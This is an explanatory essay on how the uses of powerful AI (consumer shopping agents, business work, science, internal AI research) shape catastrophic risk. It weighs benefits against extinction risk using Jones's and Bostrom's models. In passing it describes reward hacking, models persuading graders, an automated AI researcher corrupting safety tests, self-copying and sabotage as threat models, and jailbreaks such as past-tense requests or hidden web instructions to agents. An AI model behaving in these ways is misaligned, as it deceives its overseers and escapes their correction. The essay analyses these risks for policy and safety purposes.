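# What highly capable AI will be used for, and how its uses change the risks of building it

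## Why the use of an AI system changes the risk of building it

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks without rebuilding it. The best-known examples are the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can recommend running shoes, write software, summarise virology papers or help its developer train the next model. Its abilities limit how much harm or good it can do. Within those limits, the outcome depends heavily on which jobs people give it, who pays for them and what the system may do without human approval.

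### Deployment, pathways and stakes

Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether for customers or inside the company that made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses the word in this broad sense. But California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most powerful models, uses "deploy" only for making a model available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The statute has separate rules for a developer's internal use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to a state emergency office, by default every three months.

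A deployment pathway is a purpose that takes up a substantial share of an AI system's use, together with whoever pays for it and controls it. Five pathways bear most on the risk:

- consumer services, which users pay for through subscriptions or advertisers pay for in exchange for attention
- paid work for businesses, such as writing code, answering customers or reviewing contracts
- scientific research, from analysing data to designing proteins
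- AI research inside AI companies, where the developer is its own customer
- military and security use, which governments pay for and direct

The categories of use overlap. For example, Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code, and its own engineers can use the same tool to build the next Claude. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites.) The task is the same in both cases, but different people pay for it and are in charge of it.

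The stakes of building an AI system are the size and probability of the harms and benefits that depend on the decision to build it. Building a model that helps to find a vaccine therefore has high stakes, even if the model never endangers anyone. Catastrophic risk is narrower than stakes and covers only the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction.

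Legal thresholds for catastrophe start much lower. California's SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, puts a similar sum, about $1.4 billion, near the bottom of its scale as the mark of a national-level event, and existential catastrophe at the top. The twelve scenarios concrete enough to put a dollar figure on ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. SB 53's definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so whether a given number of deaths counts as catastrophic depends partly on who was using the model.

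### Four ways in which use affects risk

Capability alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI system is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading access to powerful models, argues that equally capable systems can pose very different dangers depending on how freely they can act alone and the field they work in. A fuller account of how use changes risk includes the behaviour that training rewards, the access and authority people give the system, the technologies it speeds up, and the money and rivals it draws into development.

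Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text and other data, then adapt it with fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data or feedback. Much of this adaptation is reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this gap can produce misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that conflict with what users or developers intend. First, the score may be a bad proxy. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade their human graders more often without getting more answers right. Second, the system may learn the wrong thing even from a sound score. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it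 and went to the old spot. How a system will be used affects these risks because whoever pays the developer influences what training rewards. A company that earns money from advertising has a reason to reward attention and purchases, while one that sells coding tools has a reason to reward code that passes tests.

A misaligned system also needs the means to do damage. The same survey lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect the danger of losing control of it: how critical the connected processes are (a power grid, say, or a financial system), what channels the system has for affecting the world, and which actions it has permission to take. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* grades autonomy from 0 to 4:

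| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only responds to direct prompts |
| 1 | Uses tools within a single turn, with human confirmation |
| 2 | Carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints |
| 3 | Operates for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions |
| 4 | Can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that broad access and inadequate oversight can give even a limited model substantial influence. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues that a highly capable system running major corporate, military or government functions would already hold the power and resources it needed for sabotage. Both arguments concern a system's opportunity to cause harm and leave open how likely it is to take that opportunity.

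Some uses of AI do most of their good or harm through what they help people invent. In its essay *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours argues that if AI automates scientific research, people may build powerful new weapons faster than they can build protections. Biology is the hard case because the relevant abilities are dual-use, so a team working on vaccines would want much the same knowledge as one working on weapons. METR cites a 2024 OpenAI document in which raters preferred a model's plans for chemical and biological weapons to those of experts 72 per cent of the time. A better plan is still a long way from a weapon, which takes materials and laboratory skill. Most of the hoped-for benefits of AI in medicine and energy also depend on faster research, and people disagree about how much faster AI will make it. 80,000 Hours itself lists reasons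 why the speed-up might disappoint, including shortages of compute (the computing power used to train and run models), energy and data, and physical tasks that are hard to automate.

A lucrative use of AI helps pay for a more capable successor, even when the use itself is harmless. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, development costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Lucrative uses also attract competitors, and a firm that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to one that does not. Governments face a similar trade-off once they treat AI as strategically important.

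### One model as a shopping assistant and as an AI researcher

Suppose a company trains one model and gives it two jobs, first helping people shop and later doing AI research.

OpenAI already runs a shopping research tool on a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, that it trained with reinforcement learning for shopping tasks. The company says it taught the model to read trusted sites, cite reliable sources and combine information from many of them. Those are good habits, but if an advertiser's fee counted towards the model's score in training, the same procedure would favour whatever claims sold the product, whether or not they were true.

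The assistant has little authority. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States on 13 November 2026, lets an agent pay for goods. According to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, the user confirms every purchase, for instance with a fingerprint, and the agent handles a substitute number instead of the real card details. That is roughly level 2 on the MAIAM scale. OpenAI plans to let customers set limits within which the agent can buy more freely, and Walmart has given $50, $100 and $200 as examples. Such a system would be nearer level 3 but would put very little money at risk, so the level of autonomy is of little use for judging the risk unless we also know what the system has authority over.

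AI shopping assistants often make mistakes, but most cost little. Infobae's *Los asistentes de IA que pagan por el usuario* (2026) reports that when Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair dryer, only 57 per cent of attempts ended in a suitable purchase or an appropriate suggestion. Walmart's returns policy covers errors made by the AI. Wide use adds a danger, because one fault in a model, or one web page with hidden instructions for agents, can affect many customers. Even so, shopping assistants speed up the development of product search and payment standards, neither of which would obviously help someone build a weapon.

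AI shopping probably adds to catastrophic risk mainly by earning money that AI companies can spend on training larger models. AI assistants still bring retailers less than 1 per cent of their web traffic, according to a Bain & Company analysis cited by Infobae. But Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports Adobe figures for September showing that visitors from AI tools became buyers at a rate 90 per cent higher than other visitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta are competing for these shoppers, and Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its site. Commercial pressure can also favour caution. In a survey for Visa, only 23 per cent of American adults trusted AI to manage payments for them, so a company that wants their business has a reason to make its agent dependable.

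Now the company sets the same model to work on its successor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has named March 2028 as the target for "a true automated AI researcher". Training would reward the model for experimental results, such as a higher score on a coding test or the same score with less compute. AI systems already find unintended shortcuts that raise a score without achieving the goal behind it, which researchers call reward hacking. This might lead a shopping assistant to make a bad recommendation, but it could lead an AI researcher to corrupt experiments, including tests of whether the next model is safe. The staff might not find out until that model was in use.

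Internal systems also have much greater access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal systems that may read a company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions for such work, which comply with any request. This is at or near level 4.

Keeping a model inside the company has some safety advantages. The users are employees whom the company knows, and it can restrict or stop the system without breaking a customer's product. But outsiders have trouble telling whether a company uses these advantages, since internal use generates no customer complaints or independent reviews. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that even before any release, outsiders may steal the model and employees may misuse it for ideological or practical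 ends.

Automating AI research speeds up AI itself, and through it every other field in which people use AI. The fear is a loop in which AI systems help to build better ones, which are then more useful for building the next. If the bottlenecks hold, the company might get a single jump in productivity instead of a loop. The competitive effect could be strong in either case. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, because AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have, and the first firm to automate their work can use its lead to extend that lead. They also think companies may start to withhold their best models from customers. Unlike a shopping service, an automated researcher can be worth building even if the company never sells access to it.

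### Why a developer cannot build a model for one use only

With a general-purpose model, a company can hardly build the shopping assistant without also building the researcher. The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines a "foundation model", its near-equivalent of a general-purpose model, as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. That breadth also makes the shopping assistant good, because comparing laptops takes reading, arithmetic, web browsing and planning. Those skills are just as useful in a laboratory or an intelligence agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems that write working code also help to create malware, and that systems that summarise scientific literature might help someone plan an attack.

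Developers can restrict use through filters, trained refusals, contracts and limited permissions. These controls help, but people get around them. Researchers have bypassed refusals by putting a harmful request into the past tense, or by asking in a language that was rare in the training data. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), others can remove the safeguards. Filtering the training data has kept models from learning about biological threats, but it removes only one body of knowledge, so a model meant for shopping, for example, can still do many other things. None of these measures bind the developer, who can give the model a new job by changing its instructions and permissions.

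A forecast of what AI will be used for needs to estimate each use's share of the total and the order in which uses arrive. Shares matter because the customers who pay the most influence training and fund the next model, and order matters because early uses change the conditions for later ones. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them, and Kwon and Casper describe how this internal use shapes which public products come out and when. The use with the largest share may not be the most dangerous. If 95 per cent of a model's work were shopping and 5 per cent AI research, the research might account for nearly all of the model's direct effect on catastrophic risk, though revenue from the shopping might have funded that research.

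### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory helps predict from costs and profits which uses companies have most reason to favour, and provides a way to weigh benefits against the risk of catastrophe. History shows who paid for earlier technologies and how people ended up using them. Usage records and company accounts show what people do with current models and where the revenue comes from. In experiments, researchers give a model a particular incentive or train it for a particular purpose, then compare its behaviour with that of an unchanged model. Measurements inside AI companies track how much AI contributes to developing AI. Case reports from science, computer security and war describe what happened when people relied on AI for high-stakes work. Scenarios describe how deployment might unfold, and their value depends on their assumptions.

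## Weighing expected benefits against the risk of catastrophe

Whether a dangerous AI system is worth building depends partly on how much better life would be if it worked, and so on what people would use it for. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, turned this into a simple test. Suppose that building the system carries a one-off probability d of killing everyone, and that everyone is better off if it does not. A planner who wants the highest expected welfare should build it only if

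(1 − d) × (value of life with AI) ≥ (value of life without AI)

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the value of life without AI to its value with AI. Population size cancels out because everyone shares both the gain and the danger.

### The value of a year of life

The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, falls as they consume more. Most people get less from a second coat than from the first. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives a number for the wellbeing that each level of consumption brings. In the family of functions Jones uses, a parameter called gamma (γ) sets how fast this benefit falls. At γ = 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, utility can't rise past a fixed limit, however much people consume.

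To compare wealth with survival, Jones also needs a value for life. Economists estimate this from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. A typical American figure is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, so they have more to lose and less to gain from risking their lives for further wealth.

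For γ = 2, and with present consumption counted as 1, the function that fits these figures is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Present utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Putting different benefits into the test gives the following limits:

| If the AI works | Value of life with AI | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption rises by 5 per cent | 6.05 | 0.8% |
| Consumption doubles | 6.5 | 7.7% |
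| Consumption rises tenfold | 6.9 | 13% |
| Consumption becomes unlimited | 7 | 14% |
| Lifespans double, consumption stays the same | 12 | 50% |

Doubling consumption would justify more than half as much risk as unlimited wealth would. Unlike the value of greater wealth, the value of longer life has no ceiling. If later years count as much as earlier ones, a second lifetime at today's standard of living is worth as much as the first, so doubling lifespans would justify up to a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. Jones gets the same figure for a world with a fixed number of births a year and no discounting of the future.

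### Jones's own cutoffs

Jones's full model allows for growth, deaths and discounting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. The planner also discounts the future by a further 1 per cent a year. With AI, either growth jumps to 10 per cent or consumption becomes infinite at once. Mortality either stays the same or halves, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years. These are the highest risks of extinction that the planner would accept:

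| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 7.1 per cent, half the 14 per cent in the simpler example. It is lower because people in the full model would keep getting richer without AI, so they have less to gain from it. The cutoffs on the right are higher mostly because of better health. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 per cent, Jones's formula would still give a cutoff of about 26 per cent.

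The choice of γ matters a lot when wealth is the only benefit. At γ = 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use their own model and similarly find that a planner with γ above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. They also consider a case where the danger increases as an AI-run economy expands, so faster growth brings extinction sooner.

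Small changes in the assumed risk can also reverse the decision. Earlier in his paper, Jones has the planner choose how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a continuing risk of extinction. If that risk is 1 per cent a year and γ is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the planner never switches the AI on at either value of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for deciding what to do.

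### Why medicine can pass a test that shopping fails

Suppose building a model carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction. In the simple example, consumption would have to rise permanently by about 14 per cent to justify that risk. Alternatively, about ten extra months of life would be enough for people who otherwise expect to live another 40 years. An AI that improved shopping might save people money and time, but even an implausibly large gain of 5 per cent of all consumption would justify less than half the risk. An AI that cured a common fatal disease could plausibly justify all of it.

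This comparison holds the risk fixed. A shopping assistant too weak to endanger anyone easily passes the test, since even a small benefit outweighs a negligible risk. A shopping assistant fails if it needs a model capable enough to be dangerous, or if its revenue pays for one.

A general-purpose model may both raise consumption and extend lives, so a planner has to weigh its likely uses together. For example, a model might be certain to raise consumption by 5 per cent if it works, with a one-in-ten chance of doubling lifespans as well. That chance raises the acceptable risk of catastrophe from 0.8 per cent to almost 10 per cent. A forecast of whether AI will produce major medical advances is therefore much more useful for this calculation than a forecast of its sales. Jones mentions protein folding and drug discovery as early signs of such advances, but a cure counts towards the benefit only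 if people would not have found it soon anyway.

### Bostrom's case for building superintelligence soon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to AI far more capable than humans and arrives at much higher limits. He compares building it to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because the patient is already dying. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical breakthrough everyone now alive will die. Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

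In Bostrom's simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it is built successfully, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. The same calculation gave 50 per cent for doubled lifespans. The limit is so high here because he assumes such powerful medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Discounting at 3 per cent a year also lowers the limit, to about 44 per cent by his equations, even with 1,400-year lives.

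Most of the paper is about when to build superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r, while the annual death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ afterwards. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it halves each year, the best delay is 3.9 years, because the system soon becomes fairly safe. If it never falls, waiting achieves nothing and the formula favours launching at once.

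Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after superintelligence and some risk aversion. With the same 50 per cent starting risk, again falling by a tenth each year, the best delay becomes 8.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still gives a 21 per cent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone after that delay.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after researchers have a finished system to examine, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He would also let safety tests influence the launch date. This plan works only if the system is safe to keep and study during the pause. If the developer used it for AI research in the meantime, the system would already have the internal access that makes an automated researcher dangerous.

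### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Jones's planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, since each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which could lower his cutoffs.

Future people affect the acceptable level of risk most when the alternative to building AI now is building it later. Suppose AI would double lifespans for the present generation and 99 equally large generations after it. If waiting one generation would make it safe, only the people alive today would miss the longer lifespans, while building it now would put all 100 generations at risk. Counting the future generations therefore lowers the highest acceptable risk from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

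Jones finds that giving the far future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because so many future people would live longer. This second result compares having AI with never having it. If people can get the same medicine more safely by waiting, the health of future generations is a reason to wait.

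*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that human extinction would destroy the world's whole future. It argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, eight billion people would die, which would be a disaster, but other minds might live for ages afterwards. This strengthens the case for developing AI faster only if those minds would have lives of value. Nobody knows whether AI systems that had killed off humanity would have experiences at all, let alone good ones.

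Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also argued about its focus on people now alive. One critic objected that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to stake humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Another reader replied that most people show far more concern for living relatives than for distant descendants. Bostrom answered that he thinks the person-affecting view is worth working out as one part of a more complex position, but does not endorse it as a complete ethics.

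### Consent and who gains

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which surgeons ask of their patients. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made the related objection that people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that counting healthy years leaves out these wishes. Bostrom replied that one can study the trade-off without settling who should make the decision. That is true, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand. A patient can refuse an operation, but someone who votes against superintelligence and loses still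 faces the risk.

How much a person stands to gain also depends on their current consumption and age. With the utility function used above, someone on half the average consumption would accept a 29 per cent risk for unlimited wealth, and someone on twice the average only 7 per cent. If AI added 20 years to every life, a person with 5 years left would benefit at any risk below 80 per cent, but a person with 60 years left only at risks below 25 per cent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want superintelligence early, and that giving priority to the worst off would therefore tend to mean building it sooner.

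This argument holds only if the benefits reach the people who bear the risk. If only one person in ten received a treatment that doubled lifespans, the average gain would justify a 9 per cent risk of extinction, but the other nine would bear that risk without benefiting.

In practice, the decisions fall to companies and governments with their own interests, not to a planner acting for everyone. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Rivalry can make this worse. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hit all competitors equally may not deter any of them. The loss appears in every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out when they choose when to deploy, and even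 a bigger catastrophe would not slow the race. This seems most plausible when each company expects that, if it holds back, a rival will launch something just as dangerous.

### Safer ways to get the same benefits

Both Jones's test and Bostrom's simplest model compare powerful AI with doing without it. People who want only narrow AI systems, built for particular jobs, would compare it with those systems instead. Suppose specialised biology tools could extend lifespans by half at negligible risk, and a dangerous general system could double them. The general system would then justify at most a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, down from 50 per cent without the specialised tools. If those tools could achieve 90 per cent of the extra lifespan, the limit would be 5 per cent.

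Bostrom accepts that medical progress from other sources would make waiting less deadly. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he writes, a 50-year delay might add no more to their risk of death than a ten-year delay would now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer a great deal. He doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and take time to spread around the world. But treatments designed by a superintelligence might face the same delays, and in his models mortality drops as soon as the system launches successfully.

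Perhaps only a general system could find the most valuable cures. If so, building narrow tools instead would reduce the danger but also give up much of the benefit.

### The cost of delay

Deaths during a delay are a serious objection to delaying, even though nobody can tell how many AI would have prevented. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the world's eight billion people. If a successful superintelligence would give everyone then alive an extremely long life, a year's delay would benefit existing people on average as long as it lowered the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points.

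Bostrom's formula sets a higher bar. It assumes a constant death rate, so for people to have an average of 40 years left, 2.5 per cent must die each year, about three times the actual share. Real death rates are low for most of life and climb steeply in old age, so more of the deaths among people now alive will come later than this assumption implies. The formula therefore overstates the harm of short delays.

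Delay also doesn't automatically make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so pausing reduces overall risk only if it removes more danger from later development than people face while they wait. A company may also have more computing power when it resumes, and so develop AI faster. The calculations are easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, then found a mistake in the code in August 2025. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

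How governments carry out a pause could matter as much as its length. Bostrom warns that work might move to less scrupulous developers, or that countries might cheat on an international agreement. He also considers a pause that exempts national security, which could shift AI work from civilian to military projects. People would then wait longer for new medicines while armed forces kept developing destructive uses of AI with less public oversight.

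## Economic arguments about which uses will dominate

Medical advances could justify far more risk than cheaper goods could, so the case for building powerful AI depends partly on how much of its work will be research. Some leaders of AI companies expect research to be its most important use. Other people expect most of the value to come from ordinary work, such as answering customers and keeping accounts.

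### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) argue that AI will create more value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy than by doing research and development (R&D). They expect this to hold at every stage, even after AI can do all the work of human researchers. Their article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, was published by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI.

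Erdil and Barnett start with how much research has contributed to growth so far. American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of this growth came from giving workers more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part that extra labour and equipment can't explain. Private research accounts for around 0.2 points of that, and they estimate that public research adds about the same. Research therefore produced about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques explain much of the remaining growth in total factor productivity.

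Research's share depends on whether investment in equipment is attributed to it. Firms buy much of their equipment only because someone invented something worth buying. An economist who also credited research with that investment would put its share closer to half.

In the United States, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent. Erdil and Barnett think 1 per cent more research has about a fifth of that effect. Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI that can do ordinary jobs has a much larger market than one that can only do research.

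However, the same figures imply that research is the better use of AI labour while that labour is scarce. Suppose a developer can supply AI workers worth as much as today's research payroll. If they all do research, the research workforce doubles and output eventually rises by about 9 per cent. If they do ordinary work, total labour rises by 5 per cent and output by only 3 per cent. With 40 times as many AI workers, research would add 56 per cent to output and ordinary work 93 per cent. Ordinary work becomes the better use when the AI workforce exceeds about 15 times today's research workforce. This calculation overstates the gains from research because it assumes that the new researchers never run short of laboratories. A company also cares about what it can sell, and Erdil and Barnett point out that most of the gains from research go to people other than the firm that paid for it.

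Erdil and Barnett's other main argument is that AI will be able to do most jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They took a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do six of them, including writing papers and grant applications, by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job would have to operate equipment, work with colleagues and keep a long project on course. They argue that by the time AI can do all this, it could do most other jobs.

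If Erdil and Barnett are right about the order, several waves of job losses would show everyone how powerful AI had become before it transformed science. They expect public opinion to change a great deal in the meantime. Voters would then already be paying attention when governments made decisions about the most dangerous systems.

### The case for science

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to be a biologist, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. His argument depends on what he calls the returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field. A small number of people make them, often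 repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR for some 25 years before anyone realized it could be used for general gene editing.

Amodei concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts that they could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. He calls his predictions guesses. The history of CRISPR shows that people miss good ideas, but it is little help in estimating how many remain.

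Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has similar hopes. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he predicted a "golden era of discovery" within 10 to 15 years. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses what he calls root node problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research. One was predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold did well enough for biologists to rely on. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. According to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*, he told staff that "the No.1 application of AI should be to improve human health".

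That is a statement about what AI ought to do. Amodei also chose his subjects for their potential to improve human life directly, and he is less confident about AI's effect on economic growth. Erdil and Barnett measure economic output. Critics of their essay have pointed out that a cure for cancer could be worth far more to people than it added to output. In Jones's simple calculation, doubling lifespans justified a 50 per cent risk of extinction, while doubling consumption justified a risk of less than 8 per cent. Research could therefore bring in a small share of AI's revenue and still provide most of the benefit that might justify the danger.

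The two sides would still partly disagree if both measured health. Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to drive most medical progress too, because researchers depend on other people to build their laboratories and make their instruments. Amodei thinks the main shortage is good ideas. A developer that wants to cure diseases should concentrate on making AI a brilliant scientist if Amodei is right, but would do more good by automating construction and manufacturing if Erdil and Barnett are.

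### The largest use and the earliest use

Most of AI's value could come from ordinary work, even if AI takes over other work first. Suppose an AI worker can do any job as well as a person and costs $200,000 a year to run. An employer would save money by using it to replace an AI researcher who earns $1 million, but not an office worker who earns $80,000. Replacing 10,000 researchers would save $8 billion a year. If the running cost then fell to $40,000, replacing 10 million office workers would save $400 billion a year, while replacing the researchers would save $9.6 billion, or about 2 per cent of the total.

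Critics of Erdil and Barnett have used the high pay of AI researchers to argue that AI will automate research before other work. They also argue that research matters more for national power than its share of the economy suggests. A government that fears a rival may want to automate research on chips, computer security and weapons before shops and offices.

The order in which uses of AI become common affects the risk more than each use's final share does. If office work comes first, millions of customers discover the faults of fairly weak systems, and governments see the effects. If AI research comes first, the developer may have much more capable systems before most people have used the earlier ones at work.

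### Why AI research may come first

Developers find it easiest to train AI on work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a computer can test a piece of code in seconds. Testing a drug takes years, and historians may disagree about the quality of an essay. Irpan argues in *Who is AI For?* that developers concentrate on code because it is useful, makes money, helps them develop AI and is easy to evaluate. Hassabis similarly looks for scientific problems with a clear objective and either enough data or a simulator that can produce more.

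Developers also know their own work best. Irpan quotes a complaint that Humanity's Last Exam, a test of AI with 3,000 very difficult questions, had over 1,200 on mathematics and only 16 on history. Filmmakers whom OpenAI let try an early version of its video generator, Sora, found that it responded almost at random to instructions about camera angles. Its developers hadn't thought about how filmmakers describe a shot.

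A company that automates AI research can use the result itself, without finding a customer. It can record how its own researchers work, train a model on the recordings and start using the model the next day. Few regulations restrict this. Mistakes also do less harm than in a field like surgery, because a failed experiment only wastes some compute, and one good idea can make up for many bad ones. Most firms lose much of the benefit of their research to others, but an AI company can keep the benefit of a better training method by using it internally for as long as the method stays secret.

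*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every serious competitor is trying to automate AI research and values other uses mainly as a way to raise money. It therefore predicts that AI will get better at research fairly steadily, while teachers and novelists will see little change for some time and then a lot at once. But the essay also says research is harder to automate than coding, because researchers have to choose which ideas to pursue and may not learn whether they chose well until long afterwards. It predicts that companies will begin with the parts of the job that are easier to score, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for bugs.

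Even partial automation could make a big difference. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei gives the example of farming, where machines that did 90 per cent of a job would let people do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent. He writes that by early 2026 AI was producing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up work on its next models. Erdil and Barnett had cited the small effect of coding tools on research as evidence against a sudden acceleration, but they wrote in 2025, when the tools were much weaker. Amodei also expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, so he thinks the automation of office work will overlap with the automation of AI development.

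A shortage of compute could limit the acceleration. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and more researchers can't fully make up for too few experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input limits output, however much there is of the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, and labour and compute started out equally important, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed up the work only about fivefold. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself. A fivefold acceleration would fall well short of endless self-improvement, but it would still leave safety researchers and governments with much less time.

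AI could also be less useful for safety research than for building more capable models, because safety results are harder to check. A company can easily see that a new model scores higher on a coding test, but it would have much more trouble telling a safe model from one that has only learned to pass safety tests.

### How markets steer invention

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) provides a general theory of how profit influences what people invent. A tool for a large group of workers has more potential buyers (the market size effect). A tool for scarce workers can also be profitable, because what they produce fetches high prices (the price effect).

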